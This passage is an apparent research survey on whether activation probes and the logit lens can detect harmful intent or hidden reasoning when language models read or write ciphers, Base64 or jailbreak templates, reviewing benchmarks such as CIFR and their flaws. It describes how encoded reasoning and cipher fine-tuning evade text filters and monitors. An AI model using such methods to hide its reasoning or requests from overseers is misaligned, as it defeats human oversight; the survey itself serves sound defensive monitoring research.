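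The researchers tested the model on 50 questions that each require two intermediate facts. For example, to name Sacramento as the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model must first identify Sally Ride and California. It answered 72% correctly. When the researchers decoded its ROT13 reasoning into English, the text contained the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling mistakes. The model was therefore reasoning in ROT13, though imperfectly.

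#### Applying the logit lens

Suppose a model reasoning in ROT13 about a cat has just written "gur" ("the") and is about to write "png" ("cat"). After the last layer, the highest-scoring token is the first piece of "png". The logit lens computes token scores in the same way from an earlier hidden state. If "cat" scores highest at layer 58, the hidden state there is closer to the English word than to its ROT13 form, which the model produces later.

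Fang and Marks measured the probability that the lens assigned to the correct English word, averaged over all the reasoning. This probability was low at layer 40, halfway through the model's 80 layers, and highest around layer 58. The English words were therefore most readable nearly three-quarters of the way through the model.

A second test found similarities with plain text in much earlier layers. The researchers gave the model the plain name "Sally Ride", saved the hidden states at its last token, and subtracted the average for random words. They compared the result with the hidden states during the encoded reasoning, layer by layer. The cosine similarity rose when the reasoning mentioned her as "Fnyyl Evqr". The contrast between relevant and irrelevant names peaked around layer 20 and then declined slowly.

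The two tests are compatible. The logit lens depends on the model's output table, which the model learned to use with hidden states from the last layer, while the second test compares hidden states from the same layer. Encoded reasoning can therefore have a recognisable meaning at layer 40 even if the logit lens gives a poor result there. A monitor that compares hidden states could use much earlier layers than one that looks for English words.

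#### Reconstructing the reasoning

The researchers also tried to recover whole passages of reasoning without using the cipher. They took the lens's top token at each position, removed repeated words, and asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite the rest as readable English. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then compared this text with the true reasoning and scored it from 0 (every sentence is about something different) to 10 (every sentence means the same).

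Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the lens's scores over layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but keeping only the high-confidence tokens from layer 58 produced the highest-scoring reconstructions. For comparison, the grader also scored the raw ROT13 text and pairs of reasoning passages from different questions. The second comparison is fairly demanding because all 50 questions ask for a state capital and the passages share many phrases.

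One published example concerns the birthplace of Theodore Roosevelt, the US president in 1905. The filtered output from layer 58 includes "Roosevelt was indeed born New York City birth place place state New York" and contains the answer, Albany, several times. The output from layer 40 contains "Roosevelt" and "New York" among many unrelated fragments, but never "Albany".

The reconstruction step can add errors. For a question about the secretary of state in 2009, only Hillary Clinton appeared in the true reasoning. The lens returned "Cond" several times as well as "Clinton", and the rewriting model added a claim that Condoleezza Rice had held the office. For the question about Sally Ride, it added her birth year and a birthplace of Sacramento, neither of which was in the reasoning. Anyone using the method would need to check the lens's tokens as well as the polished English, particularly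 for names and numbers.

The method is also not fully unsupervised. Fang and Marks chose layer 58 because the lens's output there best matched the known translations. Someone facing an unknown code would have to choose a layer another way, perhaps by picking the one whose output looked most like English.

#### Writing a code and reading one

This is good evidence that a model can write in a cipher while its hidden states still favour English words. It doesn't show that the same happens when a model reads an encoded request, because the researchers analysed reasoning that the model wrote itself. To write "png", the model could start from the English meaning and apply the cipher in its last layers. A model that receives "png" from a user must instead recover the meaning from the letters.

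The training may also have made the English unusually easy to find. The examples were translations of the model's own English reasoning, and the fine-tuning changed the model relatively little. Fang and Marks acknowledge that the model may therefore have kept its existing representations and added a conversion to ROT13 at the end. If a model developed a private code through reinforcement learning, its hidden states could correspond less closely to English.

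### When the code is in the prompt

For text that a model reads, the evidence is weaker. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) swapped tokens in a prompt, for example replacing every "school" with "apple". The prompt contained worked examples, such as reviews labelled positive or negative, so the model could in principle learn the swaps from context. In a control version, they replaced each occurrence of "school" with a different random token, so there was no consistent swap to learn.

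With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews with consistent swaps and 64.7% with random ones. The model had learned something from the consistency, though the benefit was smaller in most other tests. The researchers also used the logit lens to look for signs of decoding in the intermediate layers, and describe the trends as "promising, albeit weak". The task left many tokens unchanged, so the model could often classify a review without decoding all of it.

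*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing plain and encoded prompts. Frank used a random letter substitution, which the prompt taught through examples, and scored hidden states by how far they lie along one direction. For Qwen3 8B, that direction distinguishes politically sensitive questions about China from similar questions about other countries.

At layer 35 of 36, the 120 sensitive questions scored an average of 142.3 in plain text and 48.5 in the cipher. Ordinary questions in plain text averaged 110.5. If the model had only mistaken the encoded questions for ordinary ones, they should have scored about 110.5, so the cipher and the examples that taught it must also have shifted the hidden states in some other way.

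Frank found a difference in timing in Phi-4-mini, which received harmful and benign requests instead of political questions. At layer 13, harmful requests in the cipher scored about the same as benign ones, but between layers 24 and 29, their scores rose above the benign level. Frank leaves open whether the model was recovering the content by then or reacting to the cipher itself.

It's also unclear how well these models could read the cipher, since the experiment did not measure decoding separately. The models mostly responded by trying to decode the text or solve it as a puzzle. If a model hadn't yet decoded the prompt and was about to start doing so in its answer, we would expect a low score in the middle layers.

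Frank tried eight political questions in Base64 on Qwen3 8B and saw a similar weakening, but considers the sample too small to support a general claim. Zhang and colleagues read their two guard models at every layer, but they report only the best layer's result and did not measure ciphers or Base64. No published study appears to have compared Base64 with plain text layer by layer in a model known to read Base64.

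Open-weight models could support such a comparison. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave a few harmful answers to Base64 requests, so they could evidently read at least some of them. A researcher could give one of these models harmless sentences in plain text and in Base64, check which Base64 sentences it can decode, and compare the hidden states of the two versions at the last input token. Pairs of plain-text and unrelated Base64 sentences would provide the baseline. If the hidden states of matching pairs were more similar than those of unrelated pairs, the model would have recovered at least part of the content while reading.

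## Can a probe detect harmful intent through an encoding?

To detect harmful intent, a probe has to distinguish a dangerous request in a cipher from a bread recipe in the same cipher. Probes have caught almost every harmful request in tests with several ciphers, including ciphers not used in training, but it is less clear what they detect. In the most detailed of these tests, every enciphered request was harmful, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the cipher. Later work gives better evidence that the decoded content affects a probe's output.

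### The CIFR benchmark

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer could teach the model a cipher this way, then exchange harmful messages with it that the company's text filters can't read. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness), which measures how well different monitors catch these messages without disrupting ordinary customers.

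The researchers fine-tuned several copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each on a different dataset. Some copies learned ordinary tasks, such as general conversation or answering questions about proteins. Seven others each learned a cipher. Three of the ciphers use scrambled alphabets, two write letters as numbers, and two hide a message in innocent-looking verse. They used a large model because smaller ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, reasoned poorly in a cipher. They also tried two stronger ciphers, but dropped them when the fine-tuned model couldn't write harmful answers in them.

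Their probe is a single linear classifier applied to the model's activations at the last token in layer 32 of 80. Nearby layers worked almost as well, and performance fell only at the very start and end of the network. The researchers trained the probe on pooled activations from four ordinary copies and four cipher copies, and they consider the pooling key to the probe's success with new ciphers. The other three ciphers appeared only in the test, and none of the harmful test prompts appeared in training.

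The table shows the share of harmful requests that each monitor caught. Besides the probe, the researchers tested the fine-tuned copy as a judge of its own input, a Claude model they had not taught the ciphers, and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Cipher | In the probe's training? | Probe | Copy judging its input | Claude | Moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, first code | yes | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
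| Scrambled alphabet, first | yes | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Scrambled alphabet, second | yes | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Verse, first form | yes | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.458 | 0.000 |
| Scrambled alphabet, third | no | 0.968 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Verse, second form | no | 0.993 | 0.885 | 0.807 | 0.002 |
| Numbers, second code | no | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The probe caught at least 96.8% of the requests in each held-out cipher, and the moderation service caught almost none. The probe's accuracy on the ordinary copies was at least 99.6%, so it seldom raised a false alarm on them.

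Some held-out ciphers were more similar to the training ciphers than others. The training set included two ciphers closely related to the third scrambled alphabet, yet the probe scored lowest on that alphabet. The second number code counts as a new family, but like one of the training ciphers, it turns a message into digits.

### Harm or encryption?

Youstra and colleagues deliberately did not define harmless use of the cipher copies, so every enciphered prompt in the test was harmful. A probe that flagged all enciphered text would therefore score 1.000 on all seven ciphers. The researchers don't report that their probe works this way, and their figures can't show whether it does.

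The benchmark also sends harmful requests in plain text to the ordinary copies, and a detector that responded only to encryption would miss those. But a linear probe can add several cues together. Suppose its score before the sigmoid is

z = 4 · (harmful content) + 4 · (enciphered text) − 2

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. A harmless request in plain text gets −2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.12. A harmful request gets 2 in plain text and 6 in a cipher, or 0.88 and more than 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, this probe makes no mistakes on any of these. It would also give an enciphered bread recipe a score of 2, or 0.88, and raise a false alarm, but the benchmark would never reveal this.

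Claude and the self-judging copies could take such a shortcut because both had instructions to reject encrypted messages. Claude caught every request in the scrambled alphabets and number codes, probably without decoding all of them. It did much worse on the verse, which looks like ordinary writing.

The probe caught at least 99.3% of the requests hidden in verse, which is the best evidence in the table that it detects more than visible encryption. But one of the verse ciphers was in its training set, so if the harmless prompts contained no similar verse, the probe could have learned to recognise the verse form.

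In the paper's training procedure, the harmful and harmless examples also came from different copies of the model. The enciphered harmful prompts were run through copies trained to answer them, and the harmless prompts through copies trained for ordinary work. Fine-tuning can leave traces in the hidden states, so the probe might partly be detecting which kind of copy produced them.

A simple control would help with both problems. The researchers could send the same enciphered requests to the ordinary copies, which weren't trained on the ciphers. If the original Llama can't read a cipher either, a probe that responds to decoded content should detect little, while one that recognises encryption would still flag the requests.

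For a company that sells fine-tuning, it may not matter much whether a probe detects harmful intent or only the use of a cipher. If a customer has secretly trained a model to answer harmful requests in a cipher, the company can reasonably block all use of that cipher. This would be a poor response in a general chat service, where much encoded text is innocent.

### What changes when the training includes a cipher

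Youstra and colleagues also trained versions of the probe on different mixtures of text. Probes trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers outside the training set. Adding one cipher family to the training data greatly improved the results, and each further family helped a little more. They conclude that the model represents harm in a way that doesn't depend on the particular cipher.

But the encryption shortcut would produce the same jump, because the first cipher family provides the first examples from which a probe could learn that enciphered text is always harmful.

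The poor result for plain-text training is also hard to interpret because it measures accuracy at a fixed threshold. If harmful requests in a cipher all scored between 0.3 and 0.4, and harmless ones in the same cipher all scored about 0.1, the probe would rank them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but catch none of the harmful requests at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would fix that. Without scores for harmless requests in the same cipher, we can't tell whether the probe lacks a signal or the threshold is just too high.

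### A hundred directions

A linear probe reads a hidden state along one direction, the one its weights define. Earlier research had found that a single direction accounts for much of a model's refusal behaviour, so Youstra and colleagues looked for more than one direction that identifies harm. They fitted a probe, removed the part of the activations that it used, fitted another to what was left, and repeated this for 500 directions. In simplified form, each removal is

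h′ = h − (h · u)u

where u is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. If h = (3, 4, 2) and the first probe reads only the first number, then u = (1, 0, 0) and h′ = (0, 4, 2). The next probe has to use the remaining two numbers.

The AUROC stayed nearly perfect for about the first 100 directions and above chance until about the 300th, so a monitor doesn't depend on one fragile direction. But the researchers also conclude that a probe reading only one direction could miss harm that appears along another.

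The harmful and harmless examples differed in many ways, including the cipher, the training of the model copy, and the subject of the request. Such groups are easy to separate repeatedly, whatever role harm plays, so repeated separation doesn't show that the model has a hundred separate representations of harm.

### Before and after the model learns the cipher

A better test keeps the text and the probe the same and changes only whether the model can read the text. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained probes on unenciphered conversations to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They then put the user's messages into five ciphers and, without retraining the probes, applied them both to the original model and to copies that had learned each cipher from everyday conversations.

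The table gives the AUROC for their main probe.

| Type of cipher | Before the model learned it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Letters written as character numbers | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters written as grid positions | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Scrambled alphabet | 0.615 | 0.987 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Letters of each word reordered | 0.620 | 0.988 |

In plain text, the same probe reached 0.999. Three other kinds of probe showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67 before the model learned the cipher and 0.96 to 0.99 afterwards.

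These probes had never seen enciphered text, so they could not have learned that it is always harmful. Length and punctuation also stayed the same in both tests. The improvement must come from a change in how the model processed the text, and the obvious explanation is that it had begun to recover the content. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which the harmless text was enciphered too. A plain-text probe was near or below chance on models that could not read the code (AUROC 0.27–0.46) and reached 0.97–0.99 on models that could.

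He and colleagues say they enciphered the user's messages, but they don't explicitly say that this included the harmless ones. Their probes also score tokens throughout a conversation, so the result doesn't show that the model had finished decoding by the end of the request.

A probe can keep working after further training has changed the model, at least on plain text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than about 0.05, and sometimes rose.

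Geometry explains part of this. If the gap between safe and unsafe prompts turns 30 degrees away from the probe's direction, the probe still measures cos 30°, or 87%, of it. On one of the two test sets, the probes on the reasoning models kept more of the gap than the rotation alone predicts. Learning a cipher is a different kind of change, but a probe can evidently still work after a good deal of retraining.

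### Dangerous subject or dangerous intent?

A probe that works on enciphered text might still detect only the subject of a request. In one of the main test sets that He and colleagues used, the harmful examples were attempts to get help with biological weapons, and the harmless ones were general conversations. A probe could tell most of these apart by detecting biology. The AUROC of 0.999 in plain text suggests that the cipher test used this easier set.

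He and colleagues designed their main probe to reduce such mistakes. A simple probe that looks for the most suspicious token can raise an alarm because of one word. Theirs gives every token a score, averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time, and then averages the eight highest results:

z = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₈) / 8

Here m₁ to m₈ are the eight highest 16-token averages. During training, the researchers also penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations. A request that is suspicious throughout can therefore score highly, while a single alarming name has less influence.

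This helped, but harmless conversations about biology were still difficult to distinguish from harmful ones. The researchers compared the probes using a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the lowest rates more weight. Their probe scored 96% on the set with general conversations as the harmless examples, and 68% on a set in which both the harmful and the harmless conversations were about biology.

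They also wrote 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, that mention dangerous organisms or toxins. All the probes did worse on these, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Many of the probes also flagged a player's questions about a video game whose aim is to spread a disease.

The cipher results therefore show more about whether a probe can detect content than whether it can detect intent. A probe that picks up the decoded subject would still be useful, because a surface detector may find nothing. But the probe would also flag a biology student who used the same cipher to ask about that subject.

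### Why unreadable text can score above chance

The probes of He and colleagues still did a little better than chance on ciphers that Llama could not decode. A probe can do this without access to the meaning because encodings preserve some features of the text.

Length is the simplest example. In Zhang and colleagues' study of lookalike letters, the harmful requests were slightly longer on average, and ranking requests by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. Longer requests stay longer under all the study's encodings, so length remains predictive after encoding. Counting tokens instead of characters hardly changes the result. If the benign requests had been longer, a probe that associated length with harm would have scored below 0.5.

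Researchers often check a probe with a permutation test. They shuffle the "harmful" and "benign" labels at random many times and measure how well the probe separates the shuffled groups. If the real labels give a much higher AUROC than nearly all the shuffled ones, the result is unlikely to be chance.

A permutation test can show that something separates harmful requests from benign ones, but not which feature does so. Length alone would pass the test easily. With 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, shuffling the labels gives AUROCs centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the AUROC for length is 0.654, nearly four standard deviations higher.

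Zhang and colleagues trained probes on plain text, applied them to 15 encodings, and found that 14 passed the permutation test. They then set a stricter standard. They applied the same kind of probe to encodings that the model could not decode, where any apparent signal must come from something other than the decoded content. The required minimum, which they call a floor, was

floor = mean AUROC on unreadable encodings + 2 × standard deviation

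Suppose a probe has AUROCs of 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66 on three encodings that the model can't read. The mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the floor, two standard deviations above the mean, is 0.70. If the probe scores 0.68 on an encoding that the model can read, the result passes a permutation test with 200 requests but falls below the floor. A score of 0.85 passes the permutation test and is above the floor.

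Results for only two of the 15 encodings were above the floor set by Zhang and colleagues. The other results that had passed the permutation test were no better than the probe might achieve on text the model couldn't read.

The results of He and colleagues look much stronger by this standard. The same formula gives a floor of about 0.645 for the five "before" scores in the table above, and all the "after" scores are above 0.97. That rules out length and similar features as the main explanation, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects harm or biology.

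How reliable a floor is depends on the controls used to set it. Zhang and colleagues first used the highest score among the unreadable encodings, but abandoned this because the highest score tends to rise with the number of controls. Setting the floor two standard deviations above the mean avoids that problem, but a standard deviation calculated from a handful of encodings is still imprecise.

### A probe that recognises the request

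Zhang and colleagues fitted a harmfulness direction to hidden states for plain-text requests and applied it to the same requests in an encoding. It separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly in all four models. This was their most striking result, but they withdrew it because of another kind of error, one that even a good floor misses.

The test was flawed because the probe's training data included a plain, labelled version of every test request. Suppose a plain request for a bread recipe appears in training with the label "benign". If the model can decode the encoded version, the two versions may have similar hidden states, so the probe gives them similar scores. The probe can then classify the encoded request correctly even if it has learned nothing general about harm.

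The probe's AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811 on requests that did not appear in its training data in any form. In every model, this was lower than the result for new requests in plain text. The lowest score is below the 0.654 that length alone achieves. With the same amount of training data, the AUROC was 0.19 to 0.38 higher for familiar requests.

The floor couldn't reveal this error because its controls are requests the model can't read. If a model can't decode a request, its hidden state is unlikely to resemble the one for the plain version, so training the probe on the plain version helps little. It helps most with the readable encodings, which are the ones being tested.

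Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether Llama still represented harm when its harm gap disappeared. Based on the corrected figures, the encoding may weaken the representation, but the researchers don't claim this because 100 requests of each kind are too few to tell.

Language researchers have worried for years that probes can memorise their training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a second task with arbitrary labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. One probe, a small neural network, identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy and learned the arbitrary labels with 92.8%. The difference, called selectivity, was only 4.5 points, so the high accuracy on parts of speech was weak evidence of what the hidden states represented. Linear probes usually had higher selectivity, but they can still memorise,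 particularly when a hidden state contains thousands of numbers and the training set only a few hundred requests.

### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

Probes can take shortcuts even with new requests in plain English. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On test prompts from the same collections as the training data, the probes were more than 98% accurate, while the simple classifier was 84% to 100% accurate and usually above 95%. A probe could therefore score well on those collections using little more than vocabulary.

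Wang and colleagues then rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure, for example by turning a question about making a weapon into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When the researchers paraphrased them to remove the original phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes had apparently learned how harmful prompts in these collections are usually worded.

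The probes also made mistakes because of alarming words. XSTest contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (which asks how to stop a running program), and unsafe prompts with similar wording. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts.

These probes used the last layer, and none had been trained on XSTest. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, chose the layer using the training data, and tested them only on types of prompt that were missing from the training set. Tsatsos also kept together safe and unsafe prompts built around the same alarming words, so no probe was trained on one and tested on the other. These probes had an AUROC 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier, so they evidently used information beyond individual words.

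On prompts from other collections, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

Encoding a prompt doesn't remove this weakness. Once a model has decoded "kill", its hidden states may contain the same misleading cue as they do for plain text. If the model can't decode the prompt, the probe might raise fewer of these false alarms, because the hidden states would contain less of the prompt's meaning.

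### What a sound test needs

A test that aims to show that a probe detects harmful intent through an encoding needs at least the following:

- **Harmless requests in the same encoding.** They should run through the same copy of the model, and match the harmful requests in subject, vocabulary, phrasing and length. Otherwise the probe may detect the encoding, the copy or the topic.
- **Evidence that the model can read both kinds.** If it decodes harmful requests more often than harmless ones, a probe may detect successful decoding.
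- **Requests that are new in every form.** A request in the test must not appear in the training set in plain text or in another encoding. Researchers should also choose the layer and threshold without looking at the test results.
- **New encodings that look different.** A second scrambled alphabet is a much easier test than an encoding with another structure and appearance.
- **Comparisons with text-only classifiers.** One should read the encoded text, to measure what length and format reveal. Another should read the decoded text, to show whether the probe adds anything to the vocabulary.
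- **A control without decoding.** The same probe should run on encodings that the model can't read, or on the same text before the model has learned the encoding.
- **False positive rates for encoded text.** A high AUROC doesn't show that a threshold chosen for plain text will work on Base64.

None of these studies meets every requirement on the list. CIFR has new requests and several held-out ciphers, but no harmless requests in those ciphers. The study by He and colleagues has the best control for decoding, but its harmful and harmless examples probably differ in topic. Zhang and colleagues matched harmful and harmless requests by theme and measured decoding for both, but they chose their encodings, layers and thresholds using the same 200 requests on which they reported results.

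The number of harmless requests in a test also limits how low a false positive rate it can establish. A probe that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless encoded requests could still have a false positive rate of about 3%, since a probe with that rate would raise none in roughly one such test out of 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless requests with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

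## Does the signal hold for unfamiliar or purpose-built obfuscations?

Training gives a language model a good reason to represent "cat" and the Serbian "mačka" in similar ways, because what it learns about cats in one language then improves its predictions in the other. But the quantity that training minimises depends only on the predictions:

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the same token probability as in the perplexity formula, so L falls as the model gives the actual text a higher probability. Hidden states don't appear in the formula. Suppose plain text about cats produces the hidden state (3, 0), the same text in a cipher produces (0, 3), and the later layers predict equally well from either. A probe that reads only the first number would detect cats in the plain text but not in the cipher.

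Training therefore tends to produce representation convergence for text the model has learned to read, but convergence isn't guaranteed for other text. Even a very common cipher may need specific training. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, no prompt could get some open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, to reason in ROT13. They failed even when asked to name the capital of Hawaii, although one prompt gave the ROT13 form of each letter. Claude 3.5 Haiku could reason in ROT13.

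This limits what we can conclude from the best results with new ciphers. The probe in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* caught nearly all harmful requests in ciphers it hadn't been trained on, but the researchers had taught the model each of those ciphers.

### Codes the model can't read, or can't read yet

If a model can't decode a text at all, the content of the request doesn't appear in its hidden states at any layer. A probe can still detect that the text is encoded, and perhaps how long it is. For a single answer, the missing signal is usually harmless because the model can't carry out a request it can't decode. Zhang and colleagues tried two encodings that none of their four models could decode, and the models refused nearly every request, harmful or benign.

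The danger comes later, if the user explains the code in another message or the model runs a program that decodes it. A low score on the first message is no evidence about the hidden states after that point.

A model that can decode the text only by writing out its working is harder to monitor. A monitor that checks only the prompt would detect little more than an encoded string, and might let through a request that the model decodes later, while writing.

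Frank's experiments show that the signal over a prompt can be weak. The random letter substitution cut the score along the measured direction by about two-thirds in Qwen3 8B, 70% in Gemma 2 2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini. In Qwen3, the logit lens found refusal words for 17% of the plain prompts in the last layers, but for no more than 2% of the enciphered versions at any layer.

Frank also studied one attention head in each model, the gate, which helps start the process that leads to refusal. To test whether the rest of this process still worked under the cipher, Frank copied the gate's output from the plain version of each request into the run on the enciphered version. An automatic rule then labelled 58 of 120 Phi-4-mini responses as refusals, up from none before the copying. So the later layers could still produce a refusal when the signal reached them, but under the cipher it apparently didn't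 reach the gate in time.

No person checked those labels. The same procedure had no effect in Qwen3, but that result may mean little, because the rule had found only nine refusals among Qwen3's 120 responses to the plain prompts, leaving few to restore. Frank suggests testing detectors at several depths, since one at the gate's layer would miss whatever develops in later layers, but did not build such a detector.

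### A request in the middle of a long prompt

Many probes read only the hidden state at the last token. That position has access to the whole prompt, but important information may still be hard to read there. A jailbreak template can surround a short request with paragraphs of role-play or instructions, and the last hidden state may mostly reflect the surrounding text.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, measured the effect with probes trained on plain harmful and benign prompts. The test used new harmful requests, both alone and inside published jailbreak templates, and counted false alarms on the safe but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest. The table gives percentages for the last-token probes and for a second method, described below, that reads the whole sequence of user tokens.

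| Model | Plain requests caught, last token | In templates, last token | In templates, sequence | XSTest false alarms, last token | XSTest false alarms, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 98.1 | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 97.0 | 32.5 | 15.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 97.0 | 36.0 | 6.0 |

The templates reduced the last-token probes' detection rate by 8 to 31 percentage points. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these requests, but the probes already raised many false alarms on XSTest.

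The probes first compress each hidden state to 64 numbers, which might discard the relevant information, but raising the limit to 1,024 barely helped. Detection rose by 6 points for Llama and by less than 1 for Mistral, and fell by 8 for OLMo.

The probes seem to have been using the wrong directions. Doda calculated the average difference in hidden states between the missed jailbreaks and plain benign prompts. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length lay within the 64 directions that a probe can detect, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between the harmful and benign training prompts. A random direction in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers would average about 1.6%.

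Doda then applied the same probes at every token. In the 279 missed prompts where the original request could be located inside the template, the probe always gave the request a high score. However, the probes also gave a high score somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt, which weakens this evidence. A detector that used the highest score in each prompt caught all the jailbreaks but also flagged all the XSTest prompts.

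Long prompts make this almost inevitable. If a probe has a chance q of a false alarm at each of n tokens, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one error is 63%. Real errors at neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the chance still grows with length.

Doda's second method looks at how the hidden states change along the prompt. It uses two hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical models of a sequence that moves between a few unobserved states. One was fitted to plain harmful prompts and the other to benign ones. The score for a prompt of T tokens is

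s = (1/T) · [log P(sequence | harmful) − log P(sequence | benign)]

If a 50-token prompt has log-probabilities of −4,000 under the harmful model and −4,025 under the benign one, s is 25/50, or 0.5. The threshold came from the plain training prompts alone. This method caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes missed and raised fewer false alarms on XSTest.

The test includes no harmless requests in the same templates. The sequence models were trained without templates, so they can't have learned to associate templates with harm, but long role-play prompts might happen to resemble the harmful examples more than the benign ones. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose failures and calls for tests that control for length.

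One of the two best detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages its results over a sliding window of tokens and uses the highest average. This is a compromise between reading one token and reacting to any token. No single method was best on every kind of test data, and attackers still got past each of them more than 1% of the time.

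When a request is encoded, even the hidden states at its own tokens may not represent its meaning. The meaning might appear several tokens late, in deeper layers than usual, or only when the answer begins. A sequence model fitted to plain text could miss that pattern, and Doda did not test encoded requests separately.

### From one family of attacks to another

Jailbreaks differ so much in form that a detector trained on some may not recognise others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* on 10,800 attempts built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, including leetspeak. Their probes used the hidden state at the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Another language model had labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.

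When the training data included every method, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. The table shows the average accuracy of linear probes and small neural networks on the methods left out, along with the success rate of the most effective method.

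| Model | Success rate of best method | Linear probe, new methods | Neural network, new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 35% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 64% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | over 90% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | over 60% | 41% | 51% |

These results are poor, and for some models they are worse than they look. Each held-out set seems to contain all 300 attempts with one method. For Llama 3.2 3B, no method worked on more than 14% of attempts, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time, compared with at most 64% for the trained probes.

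Part of the problem may be the threshold. The probes were trained on data in which half the attempts succeeded, so they may predict success too often for a method that rarely works, even if they rank its attempts fairly well. Accuracy can't distinguish a poorly placed threshold from a complete loss of signal.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt, though they note that universal features could still exist in a form their probes can't detect. The features they found do affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers used the neural-network probes to shift the hidden states away from predicted jailbreak success, the average rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%.

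The study is less discouraging for detecting harmful intent than it first appears, because all 10,800 attempts were harmful and the probes had to learn what makes an attack succeed rather than what makes a request harmful. A signal of harmful content could carry over from leetspeak to role-play even if the reasons for success don't.

Probes can also transfer well to attacks they weren't trained on. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as a web page. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 8B to detect one of six types of injection and tested each probe on the other five. In every test, the probe scored every injected text above every clean one. The probes also typically gave the correct label a probability of 76% to 86% (log-loss was mostly between 0.15 and 0.27). But none of the six types was designed to evade the probes, and the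 results don't show which difference between injected and clean text the probes had learned.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Testing a probe on harmless text that closely matches the attacks can reveal what it has learned. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared conversations containing an injection with clean versions of the same conversations. The probes' median AUROC was 0.99 in the standard test and 0.87 against the clean versions. Training on matched clean conversations kept it at 0.98 for applications that appeared in the training data, so better training examples can fix much of this weakness.

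Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, found a much larger drop. Their method needs no trained probe. It applies the logit lens at each token of a prompt and measures the uncertainty of the resulting next-word prediction as entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Two equally likely words give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% chance of one word and a 1% chance of another give 0.06.

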